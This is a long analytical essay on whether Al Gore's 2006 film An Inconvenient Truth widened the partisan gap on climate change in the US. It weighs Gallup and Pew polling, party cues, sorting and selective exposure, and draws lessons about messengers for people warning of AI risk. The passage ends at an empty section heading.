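# Al Gore, An Inconvenient Truth and the partisan divide over climate change: evidence on a messenger effect and its lessons for AI risk

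## Al Gore, the 2006 film and the charge that he divided the public

Al Gore was US vice president under Bill Clinton from 1993 to 2001 and lost the 2000 presidential election as the Democratic candidate. He then became the country's best-known voice on climate change, mainly through the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. Over the same decades, Americans split along party lines over climate change. Critics say Gore contributed to this split because Republicans turned away from the issue partly in response to a Democrat they disliked becoming its public face. Others say the evidence rules this out. The question is relevant to people who warn about the risks of artificial intelligence, who must also decide who should speak for them and how much a speaker's politics matters.

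### Gore's record before the film

Gore learned about global warming at Harvard, in a course taught by Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. As a young Democratic congressman from Tennessee, he held some of the earliest hearings on the subject. When the Reagan administration cut climate research in the early 1980s, he led hearings against the cuts, according to *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts. His book *Earth in the Balance*, published in June 1992, described the world's ecological problems and proposed a "Global Marshall Plan" to deal with them. It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Clinton picked him as his running mate that summer, so Gore gained national attention as an environmental author and as the Democratic candidate for vice president at almost the same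 time.

In office he pushed for a tax on energy, which the administration dropped in 1993 for a much weaker tax on gasoline. He also helped broker the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a treaty that set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. Before the Kyoto conference, senators of both parties had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries from such limits. Gore signed the protocol in 1998 as a symbolic act, and Clinton never sent it to the Senate.

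Gore ran for president in 2000 partly on a pledge to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. He lost to George W. Bush after the Supreme Court ended a recount fight in Florida. From then on, he spoke about the climate as a former candidate whom about half the voters had voted against.

### The film

After the defeat Gore went back to a slide show on global warming that he had put together years earlier. By his own estimate he gave it more than a thousand times. The producer Laurie David saw a ten-minute version at a public meeting in New York in 2004 and recruited the people who turned it into a film, including the director, Davis Guggenheim. Most of *An Inconvenient Truth* is the lecture itself, with graphs, photographs of shrinking glaciers and ice-core records of carbon dioxide. Between the slides are scenes about the death of Gore's sister from lung cancer, his son's near-fatal accident and the lost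 election. Gore later recalled that Guggenheim wanted these scenes because he thought a cinema audience needs a character to follow, and that the character had to be Gore. Because Gore also opens the film by introducing himself as the man who "used to be the next president of the United States", a viewer could hardly take in the science without also taking in the politician.

The film premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2006, then opened in New York and Los Angeles on 24 May and nationally on 2 June. It cost about $1.5 million to make and earned about $24 million in the United States and $26 million abroad, making it one of the highest-earning documentaries up to that time. It won the Academy Award for best documentary feature, and its theme song won another. In October 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations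 body that assesses climate science. Critics disputed the film's facts as well as its politics. A British High Court ruling of 2007 listed nine errors in it but still let schools show it, as long as guidance notes came with it (Campbell, 2022, *An Inconvenient Truth (film)*).

Gore is still closely associated with climate change. The host of Heatmap's *Al Gore on AI, ‘An Inconvenient Truth,’ and the Biggest Surprises* (2026) introduced him as "the original climate influencer". His opponents still bring him up as well. Skeptical Science's *A look back at ‘An Inconvenient Truth,’ 20 years later* counts a dozen mentions of Gore and his film in a single October 2025 episode of Joe Rogan's podcast.

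### The charge

The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks stated the charge simply in October 2012. Once Gore became the spokesman for global warming, he wrote, "no Republican could stand shoulder to shoulder with him and survive" (as quoted in *Really, David Brooks?* (2012), a reply on the environmental law blog Legal Planet). Brooks was talking about politicians, and he argued that the film made it too politically risky for Republicans in office to work with Democrats.

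In a *New York Times* op-ed on 8 April 2014, "Global Warming Scare Tactics", Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger charged that Gore's film had helped divide the public. They ran the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research organisation often at odds with other environmentalists. The op-ed drew angry replies, including one from Breyman (2014), in *Climate Change Messaging*, who called their institute "pseudo-contrarian". Nordhaus and Shellenberger defended themselves in the Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014). They cited polls in which Democrats and Republicans were further apart in 2008 than in 2006, and said this was unsurprising after a heavily promoted film with "a famous partisan and former Democratic presidential nominee using highly loaded language". They also pointed to Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies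 climate opinion at Yale and had told an interviewer that many of the people most dismissive of global warming think of Gore when they hear the term, feel intense dislike, and so disregard what he says. He added that this dislike predated the film.

One critic accused the pair of contradicting themselves, since they had written in 2007 and 2009 that the film did little to raise the issue's standing with the public. They replied that the film had done little for the issue's standing and had also contributed to polarisation. The two claims are consistent, because average concern can stay the same when it rises in one party and falls in the other.

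In a 2017 article in The Conversation, political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula explained how Gore could have divided the public. They argued that voters who are unsure about a new issue look to party leaders for guidance, and that the news media carry the leaders' signals. On climate change, the clear signals came from Democrats, and Gore was the most visible of them. His message favoured action, but they thought it probably helped turn Republicans against action, because to them he was "simply a Democratic politician they disliked". Merkley and Stecula concluded that a cause needs an effective messenger as well as a good message. They wrote only that the film "might have" had this consequence and that Gore "likely" played a role. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, extended the argument from Gore to Democratic leaders in general.

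Critics often make a different complaint alongside this one. Pielke argues in *The Legacy of Al Gore's "An Inconvenient Truth" 20 Years Later* that the film's worst legacy is within science, because Gore urged climate scientists to get involved in politics and they did. Whether or not that is right, it concerns the conduct of scientists, and one could accept it while believing that Gore did not change public opinion.

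### The denial

Joe Romm (2012), in *“Exciting” Public Opinion Study Debunks Claim Al Gore Polarized the Climate Debate*, interviewed the sociologist Robert Brulle about his new statistical study of what changed public concern about climate change between 2002 and 2010. Brulle said the study should "close down forever the idea that Al Gore caused the partisan polarization". Two years later, a critic of Nordhaus and Shellenberger quoted Brulle and a fellow sociologist, Aaron McCright, as saying that no reputable researcher would claim Gore had even contributed to the polarization.

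Those who reject the charge blame other causes. The reply to Brooks on Legal Planet lists industry groups that paid for campaigns against climate science long before the film, former oil and gas lobbyists in the Bush administration, campaign money that went mostly to Republicans, and the recession. Brulle and Jenkins, in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, point to a Republican counter-campaign that began in 2007. In NPR's *Al Gore talks about the evolution of 'An Inconvenient Truth'* (2026), Gore recalled "tremendous bipartisan support" soon after the film and noted that John McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008, favoured action on climate. He said that support ended because of *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed corporations to spend without limit on elections.

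Organised opposition and Gore's prominence may be parts of the same explanation for the partisan divide. Khan (2012), in *How Al Gore Galvanized the Climate Change Movement*, quotes Myron Ebell, who campaigned against climate regulation from a free-market think tank and was glad to have such a divisive opponent: "He was a wonderful target for our side." Gore maintained, on winning the Nobel prize, that "the climate crisis is not a political issue", but Ebell's side had good reason to treat it as one, and Gore made that easier.

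### How a speaker's party can move opinion

A local election can illustrate the terms political scientists use for this. A Republican voter has no strong view on a ballot measure to borrow money for new water pipes. On her way in to vote, she sees a sign that reads "Your local Democrats urge you to vote yes". The sign is a **party cue**, information about where a party or its leaders stand that people use to form their own view. It is an **out-party cue** for her, because it comes from the party she opposes, and an **in-party cue** for her Democratic neighbour. The Republican voter may ignore the sign or even follow it. But if she votes no and would have voted yes without seeing it, her reaction is **backlash**, a movement of opinion away from the position the speaker urges.

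Using such cues is reasonable. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, explains that they spare people effort, especially on subjects like climate science that few can check for themselves. But the cues can be very crude. Guber gives the example of Jim Inhofe, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, who reminisced on the Senate floor in 2015 about an igloo that his family had built after a snowstorm and named "Al Gore's New Home". A Republican listener learns from this story where a senior Republican stands and that Gore, a Democrat, is on the other side, but nothing about climate science.

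The **partisan gap** is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a poll question. Suppose that 60 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans favour the water pipes before the signs go up, a gap of 10 points. If the share of Democrats then rises to 75 per cent and the share of Republicans stays at 50, the gap grows to 25 points. The gap would also be 25 points if Democrats had stayed at 60 per cent and Republicans had fallen to 35, and in that case it would be reasonable to suspect backlash. A wider gap is therefore poor evidence of backlash until one knows which party moved.

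Last, a **messenger effect** is the part of a message's effect that comes from who delivers it, with the content held fixed. To find it in the example, someone would have to post the same appeal on every street, randomly choose which streets get signs with the Democrats' name and which get the town engineer's, and compare the votes.

### Three claims under one charge

Three separate claims about Gore run together in this dispute:

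- (a) Gore started the partisan gap on climate change.
- (b) Gore widened the gap after 2006.
- (c) A different speaker with the same message and the same reach would have widened it less.

In much of the quarrel, one side attacks one of these claims while the other defends a different one. Brulle's remark in 2012 was about whether Gore *caused* polarisation, which most naturally means (a). Nordhaus and Shellenberger wrote that the film *contributed* to it, which is (b). Merkley and Stecula's advice about choosing a messenger makes sense only if (c) is true.

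Claim (a) depends mostly on dates. The useful evidence is votes in Congress and polls in which supporters of both parties answered the same question well before the film, compared with the stages of Gore's career. If the parties had already separated by 2006, the film cannot have started the divide, though Gore might still have done so as vice president. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* comes closest to supporting (a). It calls Gore the "key figure" in an alliance of environmentalists, climate scientists and congressional Democrats that formed in the 1980s, and adds that environmentalists made no serious effort to find a Republican of similar stature. But it stops well short of saying that Gore began the divide, because it gives equal weight to a second alliance, of fossil fuel companies, climate sceptics and conservative think tanks, which took shape from about 1990.

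Comparing polls from before and after the film is not enough to establish (b). The gap may have been growing already, so we would need to know whether it grew faster after the film. Some of the growth may be **party sorting**, where the gap widens because people change party rather than their view of the issue. The years after 2006 also brought a recession, a new president and the Republican counter-campaign, any of which could have pushed the parties apart. It would support (b) if Republican opinion shifted when Gore was in the news and held still when he was not. Gore's own account can be tested in a similar way. If *Citizens United* ended bipartisan support, the break should come after January 2010.

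No poll can settle (c), because it is a claim about what would have happened with a different presenter, and there was only one film, with one presenter. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford specialist in public opinion, told Romm that the question was whether the substance of the message mattered or the fact that a politician delivered it, and that researchers could test this. The test is an experiment in which people read or hear the same words attributed to different speakers. Claim (c) is also the only one of the three that describes a messenger effect in the strict sense. Nordhaus and Shellenberger's complaint combines the messenger with the message, since they objected to Gore's party, his apocalyptic language and his demand that Americans change how they live, and a Republican reading the same script might also have put off plenty of Republicans.

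Claim (c) could be true without any backlash. Gore may have persuaded a few Republicans when someone else would have persuaded more, which would have left the gap wider than it need have been. The effect could also be indirect. If Gore was as good a target as Ebell thought, his prominence may have drawn more attacks from Republican leaders and commentators, and ordinary Republicans may have followed those cues from their own party without ever listening to Gore. An experiment that puts his name above a paragraph of text would not detect this indirect effect.

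(c) also depends heavily on the phrase "the same reach". Gore could fill cinemas partly because he had been vice president and had nearly become president, and a climatologist with the same slides would probably have drawn a far smaller audience. Holding reach fixed is the right way to isolate the effect of the messenger, but someone choosing a spokesperson cannot hold it fixed. So (c) could be true and Gore could still have been the best messenger available in 2006.

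## When Republicans and Democrats moved apart on climate change

Pollsters have asked the same climate questions often enough to show when the partisan gap opened and whether it widened faster after Gore's film. The earliest detailed evidence comes from a campaign that Gore helped lead as vice president.

### The Kyoto campaign of 1997

In *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) measured public opinion before and after the Clinton administration's campaign to win support for the Kyoto treaty. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 688 adults between 17 September and 5 October 1997, the day before a White House conference on climate opened the campaign. They put the same questions to a new random sample of 725 adults between 20 December and 13 February, after the Kyoto talks. The researchers counted 224 television stories on global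 warming from October to December, up from 12 in the previous three months. Clinton and Gore called warming a real threat while many prominent Republicans voiced doubts, so the public got cues from both parties.

Opinion in the public as a whole barely changed, with the share who thought the world had been warming going from 77 to 79 per cent. But people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans moved apart. Before the campaign, 73 per cent of the strong Democrats and 68 per cent of the strong Republicans thought the world had been warming. Afterwards, the shares were 87 and 69 per cent. The gap grew from 5 points to 18, almost entirely because the Democrats' share rose. The gap over whether the world would warm in future grew from 9 points to 22, mostly because the Republicans' share fell from 66 to 55 per cent, while the Democrats' rose from 75 to 77. Of these changes,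 only the fall among Republicans looks like backlash.

*American Opinion on Global Warming*, the same team's article in the policy magazine Resources, reports that the partisan gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20 among people who said they knew little or nothing about the subject, but only from 9 to 11 among people who said they knew more. One would expect this pattern if people with little knowledge of their own were relying on cues from their party.

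The groups were small, with 115 strong Democrats and 81 strong Republicans in the first survey and 73 and 89 in the second. Chance alone could move the gap between them by as much as 18 points from one survey to the next, which is more than it moved on either question. The gap also grew on two questions about pollution policy, which helps, but the same few people answered all four questions. Strong Democrats also fell from 17 per cent of the first sample to 10 per cent of the second. If the less committed had stopped calling themselves strong Democrats, the rest would have looked more worried about the climate even if nobody had changed their mind.

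The study also cannot separate Gore's effect from that of Clinton, who led the campaign as president. But its results from just before the campaign are some evidence against the claim that Gore started the divide. By September 1997, *Earth in the Balance* had been out for five years and Gore had been vice president for more than four and a half, yet strong partisans were only 5 points apart on whether warming was happening. Gallup also found little difference that year. Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, an analysis on Gallup's website, reports that 47 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats said the effects of warming had already begun. However, 34 per cent of Republicans thought news coverage of warming was exaggerated, compared with 23 per cent of Democrats.

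Politicians divided over the environment before the public divided over climate change. Dunlap notes that Republicans in Congress had cast somewhat fewer pro-environmental votes than Democrats since 1970, and that the difference became much more noticeable after Republicans won the House of Representatives in 1994. The Kyoto campaign may have started the public divide, and if so, Gore shares the responsibility with Clinton and with the Republicans who responded to them.

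### Gallup's figures from 2001 to 2010

Gallup asked about global warming every March from 2001, in telephone polls of 1,000 to 1,060 adults. The timing is useful because the March 2006 poll came about two months before *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in cinemas. The table below gives the percentage of each group who said the effects of global warming had already begun. The figures come from *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011). They are rounded, and each gap is calculated from the rounded figures.

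| March of | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 | 67 | 49 | 18 |
| 2002 | 57 | 47 | 10 | 62 | 43 | 19 |
| 2003 | 60 | 42 | 18 | 67 | 42 | 25 |
| 2004 | 57 | 42 | 15 | 66 | 43 | 23 |
| 2005 | 64 | 41 | 23 | 65 | 44 | 21 |
| 2006 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 75 | 44 | 31 |
| 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 | 65 | 46 | 19 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 34 | 73 | 50 | 23 |
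| 2009 | 68 | 32 | 36 | 73 | 34 | 39 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 | 74 | 30 | 44 |

The partisan gap more than doubled between 2001 and March 2006, when Gore held no office and the film had not been released. Crooked Timber's *Global warming as a partisan issue* (2007) cites other polls in which the gap also widened, with belief in warming falling from 31 to 26 per cent among Republicans between 1998 and 2006 and rising from 39 to 46 per cent among Democrats.

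"Already begun" is only one of six questions that Gallup has asked regularly. The others are whether human activity is the main cause of warming, whether the news exaggerates its seriousness, whether most scientists believe it is happening, whether it will seriously threaten the respondent's way of life, and how much the respondent worries about it. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, give the party figures for all six. The average gap across the six questions, counting only people who worry "a great deal" on the last one, was:

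- 16 points in March 2001
- 27 points in March 2006
- 30 points in March 2008
- 37 points in March 2010

The gap grew by a little over 2 points a year in the five years before the film, about 1.6 points a year in the two years after it, and more than 3 points a year in the next two. An average over six different questions is a crude measure, but it does not support the idea that the film sped up the division.

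### How each side found its evidence

Nordhaus and Shellenberger also used Gallup polls but reached the opposite conclusion. In the Breakthrough Institute's reply to its critics, they cited the share of each party who told Gallup that they worried about global warming "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The gap between the parties on that measure rose from 24 points in 2006 to 35 in 2008. They also cited Pew Research Center results for the same years, in which the gap rose from 26 to 31 points on whether humans cause warming and from 30 to 35 on whether it is a very serious problem.

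Romm had argued that polarisation jumped in 2009, long after the film, and that Gore's efforts had if anything reduced it for a time. He cited McCright and Dunlap's chart of liberals and conservatives, the right-hand half of the table above. The gap between those groups was already 18 points in 2001. It fell from 31 to 19 in the year the film came out, was 23 in 2008 and then jumped to 39. Nordhaus and Shellenberger objected that he had posted the wrong chart, because it showed ideology and their argument was about parties.

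Both sides quoted real figures. They disagreed because they compared different groups and different years, and counted the answers differently.

Nordhaus and Shellenberger have the better case for comparing Republicans with Democrats rather than conservatives with liberals, because the charge against Gore is that Republicans recoiled from a Democrat. But they explained the earlier gap between liberals and conservatives by saying that party elites had split first, and the chart cannot show that. Its liberals and conservatives, like its Democrats and Republicans, are ordinary people who answered Gallup's telephone poll.

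The narrowing Romm describes is also uncertain, because it depends on one high reading, the 75 per cent of liberals in March 2006, between readings of 65 per cent the year before and the year after. Gallup put this question to only about 540 liberals and conservatives a year, so the gap between them could change by 11 points or more from one March to the next by chance. Without the 2006 reading, the ideological gap stays between 18 and 25 points from 2001 to 2008. This still supports Romm's argument, because it means that liberals and conservatives did not move apart in the two years after the film. In March 2008 half of conservatives said the effects of warming had begun, their highest figure of the decade.

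The choice of years matters as much. If Nordhaus and Shellenberger had stopped at March 2007, ten months after the film opened and a few weeks after its Academy Awards, they would have found a partisan gap of 24 points on "already begun", compared with 25 before the film. All of the growth in the gap over their period came in the following twelve months. Romm's claim of a jump in 2009 has the same weakness, because it holds for ideology but barely for party. The partisan gap on this question went from 34 to 36 points that year, as agreement fell steeply in both parties.

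The same survey responses can also support either side, depending on which responses the analyst counts as worried. Nordhaus and Shellenberger combine people who worried "a great deal" with people who worried "a fair amount". Dunlap and colleagues count only those who worried a great deal. By that measure, Democrats went from 51 to 50 per cent between 2006 and 2008 and Republicans from 19 to 21, so the gap shrank from 32 points to 29.

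### Which party moved

The partisan gap on "already begun" grew by 9 points between March 2006 and March 2008. Democrats rose from 70 to 76 per cent and Republicans fell from 45 to 42, so at most a third of the growth could be backlash against Gore. The other two thirds came from Democrats moving towards the view he was urging. Even the 3-point Republican fall is uncertain, because each poll interviewed roughly 400 people on each side, and a party's figure could move by 7 points between two polls through chance alone.

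The six questions give the following picture for the same two years, using the figures from Dunlap and colleagues:

| Percentage who said | Democrats, 2006 to 2008 | Republicans, 2006 to 2008 | Gap, 2006 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects have already begun | 70 to 76 | 45 to 42 | 25 to 34 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 69 to 72 | 44 to 40 | 25 to 32 |
| The news exaggerates it | 14 to 17 | 52 to 59 | 38 to 42 |
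| Most scientists believe it is happening | 75 to 75 | 55 to 54 | 20 to 21 |
| It will be a serious threat in my lifetime | 45 to 49 | 23 to 26 | 22 to 23 |
| I worry about it a great deal | 51 to 50 | 19 to 21 | 32 to 29 |

Republicans became slightly more likely to feel threatened and worried, and somewhat less likely to accept that warming had begun or that people were causing it. Their largest shift was in their view of the news coverage, which 59 per cent thought exaggerated in 2008, up from 52 per cent. A reaction to Gore would most likely appear here, because he was a large part of that coverage. But the share was already 59 per cent in 2004, two years before the film.

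Over a longer period, Democrats account for even more of the change. In Gallup's online figures, the share of Democrats who said the effects had begun rose by 30 points between 1997 and 2008, while the Republican share fell by 6. Krosnick, Malka and Yeager, in *Getting Warmer*, found a similar pattern in their own surveys, with Democrats and people without a party moving towards the scientific consensus and Republicans changing comparatively little. Up to 2008, then, the gap widened mostly because Democrats became more convinced, and its size alone doesn't show that Republicans were reacting against Gore.

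The best polling evidence for backlash comes from Pew, which asked whether there was solid evidence that the earth was warming. The share of the public who said yes rose from 70 per cent in June 2006, just after the film opened, to 77 per cent in January 2007, according to figures collected by the Miller Center (2008). But Discover's *McCain v. the GOP, Part Umpteen* (2008) reports that only 49 per cent of Republicans saw evidence of warming in 2008, down 13 points from January 2007. A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, and the shares of Republicans who told Gallup that they believed in warming and in its human cause also slipped between March 2007 and March 2008.

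The delay is hard to explain if the film itself drove Republicans away. In its first ten months, when it was in cinemas and then on DVD, Republicans moved slightly towards Gore's position on three of the four Gallup questions that we can compare. They moved away in the second year. Gore won the Nobel prize that year, but according to a Scholars Strategy Network summary of Brulle and Jenkins's research, it was also when Republicans began a "drum-beat of agitation" against the idea that warming was serious. Dunlap thought the two were connected, though his explanation treats Gore mainly as a target. He suggested that a vigorous conservative campaign against advocates of climate action, "especially Al Gore", had helped to make Republican leaders sceptical, and that ordinary Republicans then followed their leaders.

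### Other explanations for the timing

Acceptance of climate change among Republicans could fall through party sorting if people who accepted it left the party. According to The Society Pages, Dunlap and McCright also use the term for people who stay in their party and adopt its leaders' view. Those people are responding to party cues and do change their opinion, so the concern here is only with people who change party.

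After a reviewer raised the possibility, McCright and Dunlap checked whether the polarisation came from changes in who identified as Republican. The share of Americans who called themselves Republicans shrank between 2003 and 2010, and those who remained were slightly more conservative, about three years older and somewhat better off. The polarisation remained when McCright and Dunlap controlled for such differences. They also pointed out that the parties moved apart fastest in 2009 and 2010, when Republicans were a little more liberal than they had been in 2008. They concluded that Republicans had changed their minds.

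Their polls sampled new people each year, so they could not track people who left the party. Suppose that 45 of every 100 Republicans say warming has begun. If 5 of those 45 leave the party and nobody changes their mind, the share among those who stay is 42 per cent. Sorting on this small scale would explain the whole Republican fall between 2006 and 2008, after the film. For the share to then fall to the 29 per cent of 2010, about 18 of every 100 remaining Republicans would have to leave, all of them believers in warming. That is far-fetched, so sorting could hardly account for the larger fall.

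The effect of the IPCC's fourth assessment report is harder to separate from that of the film. The report came out in parts during 2007, the year the IPCC shared the Nobel prize with Gore, and called the evidence for warming "unequivocal". By March 2007, after the first part had appeared, the share who blamed human activity for warming had risen from 69 to 75 per cent among Democrats and from 44 to 46 per cent among Republicans. The film, the report or both could have caused these rises. Neither seems to have turned Republicans against that view at that stage.

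Democrats won control of Congress in November 2006, making climate legislation a real prospect for the first time in years. This might alone explain why Republican leaders stepped up their opposition in 2007. In 2008 both presidential candidates favoured action, and that spring Dunlap wondered on Gallup's website whether John McCain would persuade Republicans to support it. According to Science News' *(Political) party animals*, he and McCright suspected that a McCain victory offered the best chance of winning over sceptics, and that Republicans might harden their opposition to costly new climate policies if Obama won. Obama did win, and by March 2009, two months after he took office, the share of Republicans who said warming had begun had dropped from 42 to 32 per cent.

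This drop was much larger than anything Gallup recorded among Republicans in the two years after the film. It also came before the *Citizens United* ruling of January 2010, which Gore blames for the end of bipartisan support. The ruling may have changed how Republican politicians behaved, but Republican voters' views had already shifted. After the ruling, the gap on "already begun" narrowed for a while, from 41 points in March 2010 to 25 in March 2012.

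A reaction to Obama cannot explain the whole of the 2009 drop, because Democrats fell too. Between 2008 and 2010 both parties became more sceptical on all six of Gallup's questions, though Republicans moved further every time, often about twice as far. The share who said most scientists believe in warming, for instance, fell by 7 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. Independents fell further still on Pew's question. The share who agreed that the earth was warming went from 75 per cent in 2008 to 53 per cent in 2009, the Shorenstein Center (2012) reports. A general fall fits the recession, which gave everyone more urgent things to worry about. The scandal over leaked emails from climate scientists does not fit as the first cause, because belief in warming had already dropped from 71 to 56 per cent of all Americans by October 2009, before the emails came out, according to Pew polls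 reported in Common Dreams' *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009).

The recession and a new Democratic president together explain the widening partisan divide after 2008 better than Gore does. They do not explain why the divide grew between March 2007 and March 2008, when the recession had barely begun and Bush was still in office. That year offers the strongest evidence that Gore contributed to the divide, but his awards, the IPCC report, a Democratic Congress and the Republican counter-campaign all came at about the same time.

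### Pollution, which had no Gore

Another way to judge Gore's role is to look at environmental problems that no famous Democrat was associated with. In *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they worried about six problems: global warming, air pollution, pollution of rivers and lakes, pollution of drinking water, toxic waste in soil and water, and the loss of tropical rainforests.

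In 1990 Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in how much they worried about any of the six problems, including global warming. By 2000 Republicans had begun to worry less than Democrats, and by 2010 the parties differed on all six. Guber added the six answers into a scale from 0 to 18 and estimated the gap between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican of the same age, income, education, race and sex. The gap was 1 point in 1990, 2 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

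So a good part of the climate gap comes from a wider split between the parties that Gore's film cannot explain. Republicans and Democrats also moved apart over contaminated soil, though no famous documentary featured a former Democratic candidate talking about it. Public worry about warming also rose and fell in step with worry about air and water pollution, including during the decline from 2007 to 2010. Guber took this as a sign of something broader than a backlash against Gore and the IPCC.

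Yet the gap on global warming was the widest of the six. In 2010 it was also wider than the party gap on any of the national problems in the same poll, including unemployment and terrorism. Only the gap on illegal immigration came close to the one on the environment in general. Something particular to climate change therefore also contributed. Possible causes include Gore, the cost of giving up fossil fuels, and the organised campaign against climate science, which had no equivalent for river pollution. The amount by which the climate gap exceeded the other five is a rough upper limit on Gore's direct effect, since the other causes account for part of it.

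The comparison has two weaknesses. Gore was known for environmentalism in general, so if he put Republicans off climate change, he may also have put them off other environmental causes, such as clean rivers, and the comparison would understate his effect. The polls were also ten years apart, so the gap on air pollution could have opened at any time between 2000 and 2010. Guber still found it "tempting to suggest" that activists like Gore had emboldened the opposition and helped to politicise the issue.

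Guber based this on a pattern among people who said they understood the subject. In the Gallup polls of 2001 to 2010, McCright and Dunlap found that 79 per cent of Democrats who claimed to understand global warming very well said its effects had begun, against 62 per cent of other Democrats. Among Republicans, 37 per cent of those who claimed to understand it very well said so, against 44 per cent of the rest. Guber concluded that people pick up their party's position as they learn about the issue, so efforts to raise awareness, including Gore's, may also teach people where their party stands. This is the reverse of what Krosnick's team found in 1997, when the gap grew most among people who knew little. Perhaps the party positions were still news in 1997, and ten years later anyone who followed the subject had absorbed them. But the polls cannot show whether the opinion or the claimed understanding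 came first, since a Republican who has already decided that warming is a hoax may well tell a pollster that he understands it very well.

### Since 2010

The parties have stayed about as far apart as they were at the end of that decade. In Gallup's March 2016 poll, the average gap on the six questions was between 37 and 38 points, almost the same as in 2010. The gap was smallest, at 33 points, on whether warming would be a serious threat in the respondent's lifetime, and largest, at 47, on whether the news exaggerates warming. The share who believed human activity is the main cause had reached 84 per cent among Democrats, the highest in the series, and had recovered to 43 per cent among Republicans, about the same as just before the film.

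By then, ideology and party had come to reinforce each other. Dunlap and colleagues found that 89 per cent of liberal Democrats and 30 per cent of conservative Republicans said the effects of warming had begun. That gap of 59 points compares with 34 points between Democrats and Republicans overall.

Two years later Gallup (2018) grouped Americans by their answers to several climate questions. It classed about eight in ten Democrats as "Concerned Believers". Republicans were less united. Forty-five per cent were "Cool Skeptics", 38 per cent held a mixture of views, and about a sixth were Concerned Believers.

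## Who saw An Inconvenient Truth and what it changed in them

Few Republicans seem to have seen An Inconvenient Truth in the cinema, and its whole audience was small compared with the electorate. This limits how much Gore could have divided the public in the most direct way, by making Democratic viewers more convinced and Republican viewers more hostile.

### The audience

The Breakthrough Institute quotes Leiserowitz, the Yale researcher whom Nordhaus and Shellenberger cited, as saying in 2014 that a remarkable number of people saw the film and found it moving. But he said viewers tended to be women, liberal Democrats and people with higher education, and he thought that dislike of Gore turned off at least as many people as the film engaged. He gave no percentages, and no pollster seems to have published a breakdown of viewers by party.

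Other evidence fits his description. In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) used a list of all 1,389 US zip codes where a cinema showed the film, and found that it was more likely to play in places with a high liberal vote in 2004. In the zip codes he studied within 10 miles of a cinema showing the film, an average of 38 per cent of people aged 25 or over had a bachelor's degree, compared with 26 per cent in those further away.

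People who doubted climate change had little reason to see the film. *Global Warming's Six Americas 2009* (Maibach, Roser-Renouf and Leiserowitz, 2009) sorted 2,129 adults surveyed in autumn 2008 into six groups by their views on the subject. Ninety-two per cent of the "Alarmed", the most worried group, trusted Gore as a source of information about global warming, compared with 2 per cent of the "Dismissive", who were surest that it was not happening. A post on Big Think argued that people who disliked Gore were unlikely to choose to watch him give a 90-minute slide lecture, and noted that his favourability ratings had barely moved despite the film's publicity. Just over half of the Dismissive trusted scientists, however, so they might have been more willing to listen to a scientist giving the same lecture.

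The best figures on how worried such audiences already are come from a study of a different film. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema before and after they watched *The Age of Stupid*, a British film set in 2055, in a world ruined by climate change. Before it started, 82 per cent said they were "very concerned" about climate change, and 62 per cent had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on it. Gore's film played in more than a thousand American cinemas and probably drew a broader audience, but most of its viewers also went because they cared about the subject.

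### How a gap can widen without backlash

**Selective exposure** is people's tendency to choose films and news that fit what they already think. It can widen the partisan gap even if nobody reacts against the speaker. Suppose a town has 1,000 Democrats, 600 of whom accept that the world is warming, and 1,000 Republicans, 400 of whom do. Among those not yet convinced, 200 Democrats but only 20 Republicans go to see a film about warming, and it convinces half of each group. Acceptance rises to 70 per cent among Democrats and 41 per cent among Republicans. The gap grows from 20 points to 29, although the film persuaded viewers from both parties equally well and no Republican moved away from its message.

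Political documentaries attract more viewers from one party than the other. In July 2004, Gallup found that 71 per cent of Democrats had seen or expected to see *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's film attacking the Bush administration over the Iraq war, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent of the public had seen it by then, so these figures mostly measure intentions, and some people who planned to see it no doubt never did.

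Party leaders can influence who watches a film. Bush reportedly said he doubted he would see Gore's, according to *Beyond the Box Office* (Jess Search, 2011), a study of the film's social value in Britain. This gave Republicans a cue from their own party to stay away. In Britain, the Conservative leader David Cameron told his party's 2006 conference to go and see it.

Selective exposure also affects everyday news. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026) analysed Finnish Twitter data from 2015 to 2023 and found that people on different political sides chose different news outlets and, to a lesser extent, different climate articles. When they responded to the same article, they did not consistently express sharply opposed feelings about it. Finnish news outlets have weak ties to political parties, so Americans might behave differently.

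If Gore's film widened the gap in this way, claim (b) would be true, because he would have contributed to the divide after 2006. Claim (c) would also require that another presenter could have drawn a more even audience. The remedy would be different too, because a campaign that loses Republicans through backlash might do better with less publicity, while one that fails to reach them needs to appear where they get their news.

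### What watching the film did

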